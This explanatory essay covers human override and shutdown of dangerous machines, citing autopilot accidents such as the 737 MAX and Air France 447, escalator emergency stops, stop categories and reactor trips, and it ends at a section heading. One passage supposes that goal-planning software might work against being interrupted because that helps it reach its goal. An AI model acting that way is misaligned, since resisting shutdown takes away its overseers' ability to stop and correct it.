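# Human Override and Shutdown of Dangerous Automation: How It Works and Where It Is Impractical

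## What it means to keep a machine under a human supervisor

Under human supervision, a machine does a job largely by itself while a person watches it and can step in. Airlines, factories, power stations and armed forces all rely on this arrangement for machines that could do serious harm. An airline pilot can disconnect the autopilot with a button, and the supervisor of an automated factory can press a button to stop a line of presses and robots.

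These two buttons do different things. When the pilot disconnects the autopilot, the aircraft keeps flying, as it must, and the pilot now has to fly it. This is an override, in which a person takes control from an automatic system while the underlying machine keeps running. When the factory supervisor pushes the button, the stamping press stops and nobody takes over its work. This is a shutdown, in which a person or a device brings the machine to a halt.

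Shutdown is possible in the factory because a press can easily reach a safe state, a condition in which people can leave the machine without its causing harm. A press is in a safe state when it is stopped and unpowered. An airliner's safe state is on the ground with its engines off, but that may be hours away, and someone has to fly the plane there. A car on a motorway is somewhere in between. Stopping in the fast lane is dangerous, so a driver or a computer has to keep steering for a short time to reach the hard shoulder, where stopping is mostly safe.

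An override also demands much more of the person than a shutdown does. A supervisor only has to decide to shut down a press, but a pilot who overrides an autopilot must then fly the aircraft well, perhaps after hours of not flying it. Bainbridge (1983), writing about operators of industrial processes, pointed out that manual skills decay without use, so an experienced operator who has only been monitoring a process may no longer be skilled at controlling it.

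### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers describe a human supervisor's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a machine repeatedly senses, decides and acts. A computer-controlled press that stamps car doors out of sheet steel, for example, runs through this cycle.

With a human in the loop, the computer lines up the sheet and proposes a stroke, and the ram does not move until a worker approves it. With a human on the loop, the press runs by itself while the worker watches and can veto a stroke, switch to manual control or stop the machine. With the human out of the loop, no one can intervene in an individual stroke once the press is activated. This could be true of even a simple press, such as one whose clutch will not release until the ram has gone all the way down and come back up.

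In supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automatic system, monitors it and intervenes when needed. For example, the supervisor of a press that makes steel doors enters an order for 400 doors and the thickness of the steel, starts the run, watches the force readings and steps in when a sheet jams. The supervisor works only intermittently while the computer runs continuously.

The loop terms describe a person's relation to one action. The supervisor who approved the order for 400 doors is in the loop for the order and on the loop for the strokes that follow. If the clutch will not release, the supervisor is out of the loop for each stroke once it has begun. So saying that a machine has "a human in the loop" means little unless one knows which action the human approves.

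Approval and veto both allow a person to block the machine, but they have opposite defaults when that person doesn't respond. A press that needs approval stays idle and some work is lost, while a press subject only to veto comes down unchecked. This is true whether the worker has stepped away, is looking elsewhere or can't decide, or someone has cut the cable to the control room.

The better default depends on which mistake is worse. A factory loses a few doors if the press sits idle for a minute, but a worker may lose a hand to a wrong stroke, so it is safer to make the press wait for approval. When a missile is approaching a ship, it may well be safer to let the ship's gun fire unless a person stops it.

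### The ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) produced a finer scale than these three positions in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which studied the remote control of undersea vehicles with mechanical arms. No robot of the time could do such work unaided, so they proposed that the operator hand parts of the task to a computer and supervise it, which raised the question of how much to hand over.

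The US National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) gives the scale in the condensed form most people now know. The table paraphrases it and adds a last column showing what happens at each level if the person does nothing.

| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | The machine acts |
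| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for it | The machine acts |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The machine acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The machine acts |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The machine acts when the time runs out |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Nothing happens |
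| 4 | Suggests one action | Nothing happens |
| 3 | Narrows the options down to a few | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Nothing happens |
| 1 | Offers no help | Nothing happens |

Between levels 5 and 6, the default changes from waiting for a person's approval to acting unless the person vetoes, and the human moves from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". The levels above 6 differ only in what the person learns about an action the computer has already taken. The scale does not show whether anyone could have stopped that action.

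The omission of stopping dates back to the original three-page table of 1978, which sets out what the human and the computer do at each level of this widely cited scale of human control over automation. At level 6, the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it", but the table's list of functions includes only requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the human about it. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011), Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues treat this as an apparent oversight, one of several symptoms of thinking in levels. The gap is serious for dangerous machines because the scale covers who decides and who knows, but not who can stop the machine.

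A single number for a machine's level of automation also leaves out a lot, because a machine can do one part of a job alone and leave another part entirely to people. The National Research Council therefore distinguished between gathering information, choosing an action and carrying it out. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) identified four functions, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting.

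The collision-avoidance system on airliners, known as TCAS, shows why the division into four functions helps. Acquiring and analysing are almost fully automatic, since the system picks up signals from the transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates how soon each will come close without the crew's involvement. If a collision threatens, the system gives the pilot a single instruction, such as to climb or to descend, which puts deciding at about level 4. Acting is at the bottom of the scale, since the pilot normally flies the manoeuvre by hand. On some Airbus models the autopilot can fly it instead, which changes only the acting function but means that the manoeuvre goes ahead unless the pilot disconnects the autopilot.

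The scale is less dependable than its fame suggests. The National Research Council itself describes the levels as qualitative and relative. Johnson and colleagues doubt that the levels form an order from less automation to more, because a computer that filters the options may hold more power than the person who "decides" if that person has no other way of knowing what the options are. They also note that the 1978 table covered only "a single elemental decisive step", and that later researchers applied it to whole systems and teams. Sheridan himself remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than he expected. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a defence of such frameworks by the human-factors researcher David Kaber, go further and dispute that the frameworks are any use for designing or operating highly automated systems.

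The scale is still useful, but it is best treated only as a vocabulary. The National Research Council's one piece of design advice about it is that tasks with more uncertainty and risk belong at lower levels of automation. A computer may hand an aircraft over from one controller to another, since the consequences are easy to predict. Sending an instruction to the aircraft is riskier, because the pilot may be unable to comply or may carry it out wrongly. This advice is sensible for air traffic control, but it assumes that giving a person more control improves the result, and the most dangerous tasks are sometimes also the ones that leave a person the least time to act.

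### The argument for a supervisor

That assumption is very common, and lawmakers have begun to build on it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require people to oversee AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines such oversight as people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when they need to, and measures its effectiveness by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. This is the right test, because assigning a human supervisor is a safety measure only if it reduces harm.

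A related phrase, "meaningful human control", came out of the debate over autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace it to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 and concede that it still has no agreed definition. One reading that they report is that people can make informed choices in adequate time to influence the system and so get the results they want or limit harm. There are several separate conditions packed into that, and it is easier to test them one at a time. Spelled out, the case for putting a machine under a human supervisor runs as follows:

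1. An intervention exists, and it leads somewhere safe.
2. There is time to carry it out before the harm occurs.
3. The person notices that something is wrong.
4. The person judges the situation better than the machine does.
5. The harm that interventions prevent is greater than what they cost.
6. The machine does not work against the intervention.

If all six hold, the machine does less harm with the supervisor than without, but the argument fails if even one does not. For example, a skilled pilot with ten seconds of warning cannot help if the manoeuvre takes twenty.

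The first two premises are more about the machine and its surroundings than about the person. A stop button satisfies the first premise for a press but would not for an aircraft in flight.

A supervisor must notice a fault before judging it, and people are worse at noticing faults than at judging them. The National Research Council lists monitoring for unexpected, infrequent events among the weaknesses of air traffic controllers. It also finds that controllers are very effective at solving problems when they have accurate information that stays in front of them, and that they are better than automation when the problem calls for creativity. Giving supervisors a screen to watch does not fix the weakness in monitoring, because users cannot sustain awareness of a system's state passively, according to the human factors design standard of the FAA, the US aviation regulator.

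The fifth premise is there because intervention always has a downside. Some interventions will be false stops, which halt or block a correct action. A false stop at a press wastes a little steel and time, but elsewhere it may block an action that would have saved lives.

The sixth premise needs stating mainly for software that plans how to reach a goal, because preventing an interruption can help the software reach it. A press cannot switch its own power back on, so the premise hardly needs stating there.

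What a human supervisor must be able to do depends on what the supervisor is for. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three ways oversight can reduce harm, each more demanding than the last. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. If the machine signals its own failure, noticing is easy, and the main difficulty is having time and somewhere safe to go. In error detection, the person has to spot a faulty output that may look much like a good one. In synergy, the person has to correct the bad outputs and leave the good ones alone, so that person and machine together do better than either would alone. People who defend human supervision often seem to have synergy in mind when the arrangement they are discussing could achieve handover at best.

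Each premise may also hold in some emergencies and fail in others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the five premises other than cost each hold in nine out of ten emergencies, independently of one another. All five then hold together in only 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, of emergencies, so the supervisor has no real chance of preventing the harm in about four out of ten. That level of protection may still be well worth having, but it is much less than most people would expect on hearing that a trained person can step in at any time.

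Ineffective supervision can be worse than none. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to prevent it. The organisation then believes it has a safeguard, and the supervisor takes the blame when the safeguard fails.

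## Overriding a machine that must keep running: the pilot and the autopilot

Pilots take over from the autopilot on almost every flight, usually shortly before landing. Taking over is much harder when a different automated system is at fault, or when the aircraft is already in trouble when the crew take control.

### How a pilot takes over from an autopilot

The US certification rule for large airliners, 14 CFR 25.1329, requires each pilot to have a button on the control wheel to disconnect the autopilot and another on the thrust levers to disconnect the autothrust, which sets engine power. The current text, *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system* in the eCFR, has wording that dates back to the FAA's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006), which covers new designs and significant changes to old ones.

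Suppose an autopilot starts turning the aircraft the wrong way. The pilot presses the disconnect button with a thumb, without looking down or letting go of the wheel. The autopilot stops moving the control surfaces, a warning light comes on, and an alarm sounds, unlike any other in the cockpit. The alarm continues until someone silences it, for instance by pressing the button again. By then the pilot is already flying the aircraft, starting from whatever speed, bank and engine power it had when the autopilot disconnected.

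The alarm must sound even when a pilot disconnects the autopilot on purpose. The FAA's *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), which advises manufacturers on meeting the rule, says this is because somebody must take manual control immediately. If a safety assessment calls for a second way to disconnect, the FAA accepts the engagement switch on the panel but not pulling a circuit breaker.

A pilot can also take over by pushing or pulling hard on the controls while the autopilot is still engaged, which the FAA calls an "override". This is a natural reaction when the collision-avoidance system suddenly calls for a climb. The FAA expects that disconnecting the autopilot this way will take significant force, and mentions 25 pounds (about 11 kilograms) as a threshold that has worked on some aircraft types. If the threshold were much lower, a pilot could disconnect the autopilot by bumping the column while getting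 into the seat. Some autopilots stay engaged however hard the pilot pushes, and the rule allows this as long as pushing against them creates no hazard. For small aircraft, the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) let the manufacturer choose between an autopilot that pilots could quickly disengage and one that a single pilot could overpower.

Pushing against an engaged autopilot can be lethal because the pilot and the autopilot may move different tail surfaces in opposite directions. Two surfaces on an aircraft's tail raise or lower the nose. The elevators make quick changes when the pilot moves the column. They are attached to the stabiliser, a much larger surface that moves slowly and holds the new attitude so that nobody has to keep pulling. Adjusting the stabiliser this way is called trimming. In 1994 the crew of China Airlines Flight 140, an Airbus A300 landing at Nagoya, pushed the column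 forward to continue their descent while the autopilot was in its mode for abandoning a landing. The autopilot trimmed the stabiliser nose-up against them, and the aircraft pitched up sharply, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. The FAA now warns manufacturers in its guidance against automatic trim that opposes the pilot.

The rule also limits the jolt when the autopilot disconnects. In normal conditions, the disturbance must be well within the crew's ability to handle. In rare or abnormal conditions, it may be severe enough to cause nonfatal injuries, but recovery must not require exceptional skill, alertness or strength.

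An autopilot can hide a problem until it disconnects. In 1985, one engine of a China Airlines 747 lost power over the Pacific, and the autopilot held the wings level by applying more and more control to the other side. Soon after the captain disconnected it, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew regained control. The FAA now recommends an alert, which it calls "bark before bite", when an autopilot is holding a large correction, so that the pilots have their hands on the controls before it disconnects.

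All this still depends on the pilot. The rule requires that a malfunctioning autopilot not cause a hazardous deviation, but it assumes that "the pilot begins corrective action within a reasonable period of time" and does not specify a time limit.

### Limits a pilot can push through and limits a computer enforces

Disconnecting the autopilot leaves other automation running. On a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces whether or not the autopilot is on. The manufacturer therefore has to decide how the computers should respond when a pilot commands a dangerous maneuver.

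Airbus flight computers limit what the pilot can make the aircraft do. In the mode Airbus calls normal law, they keep an A330 within set limits of bank, pitch, speed, structural load and angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. (If that angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift.) A pilot who holds the sidestick fully to one side gets at most about 67 degrees of bank. After certain failures the computers switch to alternate law, which drops some of these protections, and after further failures to direct law, which has none.

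Boeing traditionally designs its flight controls to warn and resist the pilot but still let the pilot override them. When the pilot of a Boeing 777 banks beyond about 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back, but the pilot can keep rolling by pushing harder.

The best argument for enforced limits is that they help a pilot avoid a mountain ahead. An Airbus pilot can immediately pull the stick all the way back and get close to the steepest climb the wing can give, without worrying about stalling. A pilot without that protection has to feel for the edge of the stall, and will probably stop short of it or go past it. Some fighter aircraft go further, with automatic ground-collision avoidance that pulls up without the pilot.

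The argument for letting pilots exceed the computer's limits is that designers do not foresee every emergency and the computer may be wrong. The crew of the China Airlines 747 pulled out of their dive at about five times the force of gravity, roughly twice what an Airbus normally allows. They damaged the tail but landed. The same flight also supports the argument for limits that pilots cannot exceed, since a limit on bank angle might have kept the aircraft from rolling over.

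Both arguments are sound. Computers sometimes misread the situation, and which argument matters more depends on how often they do so compared with how often pilots make dangerous demands.

### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units began sending false values. The autopilot disconnected two seconds later and the captain took over. Two minutes after that, while the captain was flying by hand, the aircraft suddenly pitched down to 8.4 degrees below the horizon.

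The captain pulled back on the sidestick immediately, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It fell 150 feet in that time and 690 feet in all before he got it back to its altitude. Almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. The dive injured at least 119 of the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously. Less than three minutes later the aircraft dived again, more mildly, and the stick again had no effect at first.

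The ATSB, Australia's accident investigator, traced the dive to the computers that enforce the limits. These computers compared angle-of-attack values from all three units and normally averaged two of them. If one of those two jumped away from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This worked very well unless a second false spike came 1.2 seconds after the first. The computers then treated the second spike as real and put the nose down, which is the correct response when an aircraft is about to stall.

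The disconnect button was useless because the autopilot was already off, and the crew didn't know what else to switch off. Before the first dive, none of the messages on their screens indicated a problem with the flight controls, and false stall and overspeed alarms kept sounding for the rest of the flight. On advice from the airline's engineers, they eventually turned off one of the flight control computers, but the alarms continued. They landed at a nearby airfield about 50 minutes after the first dive.

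Flight 72 counts against enforced limits, but not heavily. Nobody died, and the ATSB knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. It also thought it very unlikely that the flaw could have caused anything worse. Airbus has since redesigned the algorithm.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On the Boeing 737 MAX, the pilots had switches that could cut off the faulty automation, and 346 people still died.

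The MAX's engines were larger than the previous 737's and mounted in a different position, which affected the aircraft's stability in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which trimmed the stabiliser nose-down when the angle of attack was too high. MCAS operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, so disconnecting the autopilot did not stop it. One activation could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds. A pilot could reverse this with the electric trim switch under the thumb, but if the angle still appeared too high five seconds later, MCAS started again.

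The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them, so a single bad sensor could set it off. An alert for when the two sensors disagreed was supposedly standard equipment, but it did not work on about 80 per cent of the fleet, according to a US House investigation reported by Business Jet Traveler.

Pulling back on the column did not stop MCAS either. On earlier 737s, pulling back cut off a runaway trim motor, but Boeing had disabled that feature for MCAS, which had to work while a pilot was pulling the nose up. A pair of cutout switches between the pilots did stop MCAS by disconnecting the motor.

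One crew used the switches in time. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, written by the committee's Democratic staff in 2020, describes a Lion Air flight to Jakarta on 28 October 2018 with a newly fitted, faulty sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down while the two pilots struggled against it. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, recognised the problem and talked them through using the switches. They landed safely, but the captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log. The next morning a different crew took off in the same aircraft as Lion Air Flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft hit the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

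That crew could hardly have looked for MCAS by name, since most pilots did not know it existed. Boeing still relied on pilots to deal with a malfunction. Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond to this condition within four seconds. According to Fortune (2020), a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and concluded that the condition could be catastrophic. The version of MCAS that went into service would have moved the stabiliser about 1.1 degrees in four seconds and the full 2.5 degrees in ten.

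A test pilot is probably better prepared than an airline crew just after take-off, so the result should have worried Boeing more than it did, even though one pilot in one simulator is weak evidence about pilots in general. Boeing did not share the result with the FAA or airlines, and was not required to. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* describes a draft FAA review, begun in January 2019 after the Lion Air crash, which found that Boeing had met every certification requirement but implied that the assumptions about reaction time were faulty. FAA managers still had the draft when the second aircraft crashed.

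#### Why the switches did not save Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing issued a bulletin and the FAA issued an emergency directive telling crews to counter the movement with electric trim and to use the cutout switches. On 10 March 2019, a sensor failed just after Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 left Addis Ababa. The first officer called for the switches about two and a half minutes into the flight, according to AVweb's *Report At Odds With Claim That Ethiopian Pilots Followed Boeing Guidance*. The captain agreed, and they cut off the motor.

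This stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser pointing the nose down, and the crew had just disconnected the motor that could have moved it back. On earlier 737s, one of the two switches cut off only the automatic trim and left the pilots' thumb switches working. On the MAX, according to the encyclopedia article *Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302*, either switch cut off both, so the pilots could not disconnect MCAS and keep electric trim.

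They still had two hand wheels that move the stabiliser mechanically, but they could not turn them. The force of the air on the tail grows with the square of the speed, so flying 40 per cent faster roughly doubles it. The engines never dropped below 94 per cent, close to take-off power. Pulling back on the column to keep the nose up added to the load. A crew can relieve that load by easing the column forward and cranking while the nose drops, but this loses height, and they had little to spare.

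The pilots could not move the trim wheels, so they turned the motor back on to use the electric trim, The Independent reported, citing the investigators' account. MCAS then activated again. The aircraft hit the ground at about 575 miles an hour, six minutes after take-off, and all 157 people on board died.

Investigators still disagree about how much the crew contributed to the crash. According to AIN (2022), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) argued that if the crew had countered MCAS properly with electric trim, the forces would have remained manageable throughout, even with the switches at cutout. The NTSB (2023) also complained that Ethiopia's final report neglected human performance. France's investigator, the BEA (2023), accepted the Ethiopian conclusions about MCAS but wanted a closer look at what the crew did before MCAS first activated.

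These views are compatible. The procedure could probably have saved the aircraft, but only if the pilots had trimmed most of the way back before cutting the power and kept their speed down, while a false stall warning shook the column. The captain had more than 5,500 hours on 737s, so inexperience alone is unlikely to explain the failure. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people near an automated system often take the blame for failures over which they had little control. Blaming the crew for doing the steps in the wrong order comes close to that, because the design made the order matter so much.

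### Air France Flight 447

The crew of Air France Flight 447 had the reverse problem, because their automation stopped and they had to fly the aircraft themselves. On the night of 1 June 2009, their A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, with the captain out of the cockpit on his rest break. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot and autothrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched to alternate law, which has no protection against stalling.

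The aircraft was flyable. If the two co-pilots had held the nose and the engine power roughly where they were, it would very likely have flown on until the readings came back, which took about a minute. Instead the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, and he kept pulling back for most of the descent. It hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

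The stall warning added to the confusion. Below 60 knots of measured airspeed, the computers treated the angle-of-attack data as invalid, so the warning stopped. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed rose, the data became valid again and the warning came back.

This accident points to a less obvious drawback of enforced limits. In normal law, an Airbus pilot can hold the stick fully back without stalling, but the limits disappear when something else has already gone wrong. Pilots learn this in training, but it is hard to remember in the first seconds of surprise at night. The crew had the alarm that the rule requires when an autopilot disconnects, which signaled that they were now flying the plane but gave no guidance on how to fly it.

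In a Breaking Defense article that discusses the crash, Paul Scharre, an analyst of autonomous weapons, calls it unreasonable to expect people to do nothing 99 per cent of the time and then leap in. Igor Cherepinsky, an engineer who works on autonomous aircraft, goes further in the same article and calls the emergency handover a crutch for programmers. His criticism is a little unfair to the A330's designers. An autopilot without reliable airspeed data has to do something, and handing over to two trained pilots at 35,000 feet was a defensible choice. But the designers could have given those pilots much clearer guidance on what to do next.

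### What a usable override needs

For an override to work, the crew must be able to see that automation is acting on the aircraft, or has stopped acting, and know which control stops it. They then need enough strength and altitude to recover, and the ability to fly the aircraft in the state it is left in. The flights described above failed on different requirements.

| Flight | Could the crew see what the automation was doing? | Did they know which control would stop it? | Did they have the strength and height? | Could they fly what they were left with? |
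|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qantas 72 | They felt the dive but had no explanation | No | Yes | Yes, after about two seconds |
| Lion Air, 28 October | Only with the third pilot's help | Only with the third pilot's help | Yes | Yes |
| Lion Air 610 | They felt the nose drop but had no explanation | No | Not by the end | Only while they kept trimming |
| Ethiopian 302 | Largely, after the earlier crash | Yes | No | No |
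| Air France 447 | They knew the autopilot had gone, but misread the rest | Nothing needed stopping | Yes | The aircraft was flyable, but they lost control of it |

The cases in the table don't show that either manufacturer's philosophy is better. The Qantas crew could not overrule the computer for two seconds, and everyone lived. The 737 crews had switches that disconnected the motor entirely. Such control is of little use to people who don't understand what the machine is doing, and some crews didn't know to use the switches or used them too late.

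The title of Dekker and Woods's *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024) is a good description of the automation that caught the crews of Qantas 72 and the 737 MAX. The paper describes automation that cannot detect when its model of the world is wrong, so it takes actions that fit the model but not the aircraft's real situation. In both cases, lowering the nose would have been a sensible response to a real stall. The software was also strong, because it could move the tail without the pilots' approval, and silent, because nothing in the cockpit identified it as the cause.

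More alarms would not necessarily have made clear what the system was doing. The Qantas crew had so many that they could not work through the list of messages, and the alarms became a serious distraction. A single message naming the system that was moving the tail, and the switch that would stop it, would have been more useful than all of those alarms.

Designers determine much of how a crew can override the autopilot long before the crew boards the aircraft. Pilots can practise using a cutout switch, for example, but they cannot change what it disconnects. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts the requirements that engineers write for teams of people and robots. It places human override among a system's built-in properties, separate from the moment-to-moment sharing of control.

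Boeing's eventual fix for MCAS changed the software much more than the pilot's role. The software now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and it can never move the stabiliser too far for a pilot to hold the nose up with the column alone. The pilots of both lost aircraft were pulling back on the column, and a crew facing a faulty activation today could keep control by doing only that.

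## Shutting down a machine that can be stopped: factories, plants and reactors

An escalator is about the easiest dangerous machine to stop. It is safe as soon as it stands still, and anyone nearby can stop it by pressing a red button, though even this can go badly wrong. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous systems, treats the escalator as the simplest case and chemical plants and railways as harder ones.

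### Two accidents on one escalator

Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator in Davis station, part of the Boston area's MBTA transit network. The machinery caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. Over the next 22 minutes, more than a dozen people passed him and two of them briefly tried to help, according to Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026). None of them pressed the stop button. Someone first called 911 after about 18 minutes, according to The Asia Business Daily's *18 Minutes Until 911 Call*, and an MBTA employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. McCluskey died ten days later.

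On 31 July the same escalator caught a woman's clothing and she fell. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reported that the rider ahead of her hit the emergency stop, and the woman escaped with a hand injury. According to Perez, the escalator was stopped within about two minutes. By then the MBTA had run a campaign reminding riders that they could use the emergency stop buttons. In June, passers-by in neighbouring Cambridge had also stopped an escalator that had trapped someone, who was unhurt, according to the City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026).

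The campaign may well have helped, but these cases are weak evidence for it. The July rider was on the escalator just ahead of the woman, whereas the people who passed McCluskey were on the staircase alongside, before dawn. The two who pulled at him had noticed the danger and were willing to act, but either didn't think of the button or didn't feel entitled to press it.

The argument for a human supervisor depends on someone actually supervising. An MBTA inspector was on duty at Davis that morning but was working through the checklist for opening the station.

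Transit operators have sometimes preferred that riders not notice the emergency stop button. Perez describes how Washington's transit authority didn't publicize its escalator buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. An ordinary halt on those escalators was gradual, taking up to 60 inches (about 1.5 metres), but an emergency stop is abrupt enough to injure people. London deters misuse with fines, though it may be impossible to find out who pressed a button. Prominent signs are still worth the risk of pranks, because a needless stop usually causes only a few bruises, while failing to stop an escalator in an emergency can kill someone.

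### What an emergency stop has to do

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for emergency stops on machinery (ISO 13850), requires that a single human action trigger the stop, that the device work at all times, and that the stop override the machine's other functions. The device can be a button, but ANSI, the US standards institute, also lists wires, ropes, bars, handles and foot pedals. A worker can reach a rope along a conveyor from any point on the line. The stop holds until someone resets the device by hand, and the machine restarts only after a separate command.

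ISO's standard for emergency stops requires them to leave other protection intact, including any means of freeing a trapped person. A stop that locked a press with its ram on somebody's hand would make matters worse. The standard also treats the emergency stop as an addition to guards and other safeguards, never a replacement for them. This is sensible because the guards have usually failed by the time anyone reaches for the button.

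IEC 60204-1, a companion standard on the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. The table is based on two manufacturers' summaries, Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* and wenglor's *Stop Category*.

| Stop category | What happens to the power | Suitable for an emergency? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The machine loses power immediately | Yes |
| 1 | Power stays on until the machine has come to a controlled stop, then goes off | Yes |
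| 2 | Power stays on during the stop and afterwards | No |

A Category 0 stop isn't always the safest, because a machine can keep moving after its power is cut. A heavy saw blade may coast for a long time without power, while a motor that still has power can brake it. The right category depends on the machine, so Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* leaves the choice to a risk assessment.

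A robot that lifts steel doors off a press may work inside a fence with one opening. If a worker walks in, a sensor at the opening can trigger a protective stop automatically. According to ABB's *Safety manual for robot*, the installer can choose category 0 or 1 for this stop and for the emergency stop. Category 1 is often better for a fast arm with a heavy load because the motors can slow it along its planned path. If the arm holds the door by suction, the installer should also keep the suction on during the stop so the door doesn't fall.

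The arm also needs time to stop. Safety engineers commonly assume that people walk at 1.6 metres a second, so if the arm takes half a second to stop, a worker can cover 0.8 metres in that time. The sensor has to be at least that far from anywhere the arm can reach. A stop button outside the fence would require the same distance and an alert colleague to press it.

Category 2 suits routine interruptions, such as waiting for an empty pallet, because the robot can resume from where it stopped. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that designers should make such temporary interventions possible much more widely. One of his examples is a driver who pauses an automatic parking manoeuvre while preschool children walk past, then lets the car continue, whereas an emergency stop would end the manoeuvre.

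### A factory with nobody on the floor

Some factories, known in the industry as "lights-out" or "dark" factories, run for long periods without workers on the floor. The phone maker Xiaomi opened one in the Changping district of Beijing in 2024 and says it can make phones around the clock without production workers. Public accounts of the plant focus on its output, so outsiders have to infer who can stop it, and from where, based on how engineers normally build such lines.

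These machines usually stop automatically. A robot halts when it meets unexpected resistance, a jam at one station holds up the stations before it, and a fire alarm can shut down a whole line. A technician in a control room can usually also send a stop command over the plant's network, perhaps after checking a camera. This is useful but less reliable than a button wired to the machine, because an ordinary network message may arrive late or not at all. ABB's robots receive emergency and protective stop signals through dedicated safety inputs or special safety protocols.

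Technicians who come in to clear jams and change tools still need the buttons on the machines. Their main worry is that someone in the control room, who can't see them, will start the machine. The usual precaution is lockout, in which the technician switches off the power at the machine, puts a personal padlock on the switch and keeps the key. The control room then can't restart the machine until the technician removes the padlock.

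Slow human reactions are less dangerous on an empty factory floor, since there is usually nobody for the machines to hit. Fire and waste are still risks. If a phone assembly line starts gluing screens on crooked overnight, it may misalign every screen until an inspection camera or a technician catches the fault.

### Why a chemical plant or a reactor cannot just be switched off

Suppose a chemical plant mixes two liquids that give off heat as they react, and pumps cold water around the tank to carry the heat away. If someone cuts the power to the whole plant, the pump stops but the reaction continues. The tank gets hotter, which speeds up the reaction (a rise of 10°C roughly doubles the rate of many reactions). The faster reaction releases heat more quickly, and eventually the tank may burst.

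To shut this plant down safely, the operators have to stop feeding in the liquids but keep cooling and stirring, wait for the reaction to die away, and only then turn off the pumps. Perez calls this a sequenced shutdown. Under US law, a federal court that halts work because of an imminent danger must still let the operators wind the process down in a safe and orderly way.

A nuclear reactor has a source of heat that nobody can turn off, but its chain reaction can be stopped. In a common design, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. In an automatic trip, or "scram", instruments detect a dangerous condition and the protection system cuts the current. The rods then fall into the core under their own weight and stop the chain reaction within a few seconds. A power failure also releases the rods, which need no electricity to fall.

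The products of fission keep decaying after a reactor trips. They give off about 6 or 7 per cent of the reactor's full power at first, and still about half of one per cent a day later. In a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, that is about 200 megawatts immediately after the trip and 15 megawatts the next day. Cooling must therefore continue long after the reactor has shut down. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the reactors that were running tripped correctly when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then knocked out most of the power for cooling, and three cores melted.

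A false trip takes a power station off the grid and exposes its equipment to a sudden change of temperature, so designers try to avoid false trips as well as missed ones. Many reactors measure each danger sign on four separate channels and trip when any two indicate danger. Suppose, for illustration, that each channel has a 1 in 100 chance of giving a false alarm and a 1 in 100 chance of missing a real danger. A false trip needs two wrong channels, and there are six possible pairs, so the chance is about 6 × 0.01², or 6 in 10,000. A missed trip needs three wrong channels, and there are four possible sets of three, so the chance is about 4 × 0.01³, or 4 in a million. Both errors are much less likely than with a single channel, as long as the channels don't all go wrong for the same reason.

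### Layers of protection

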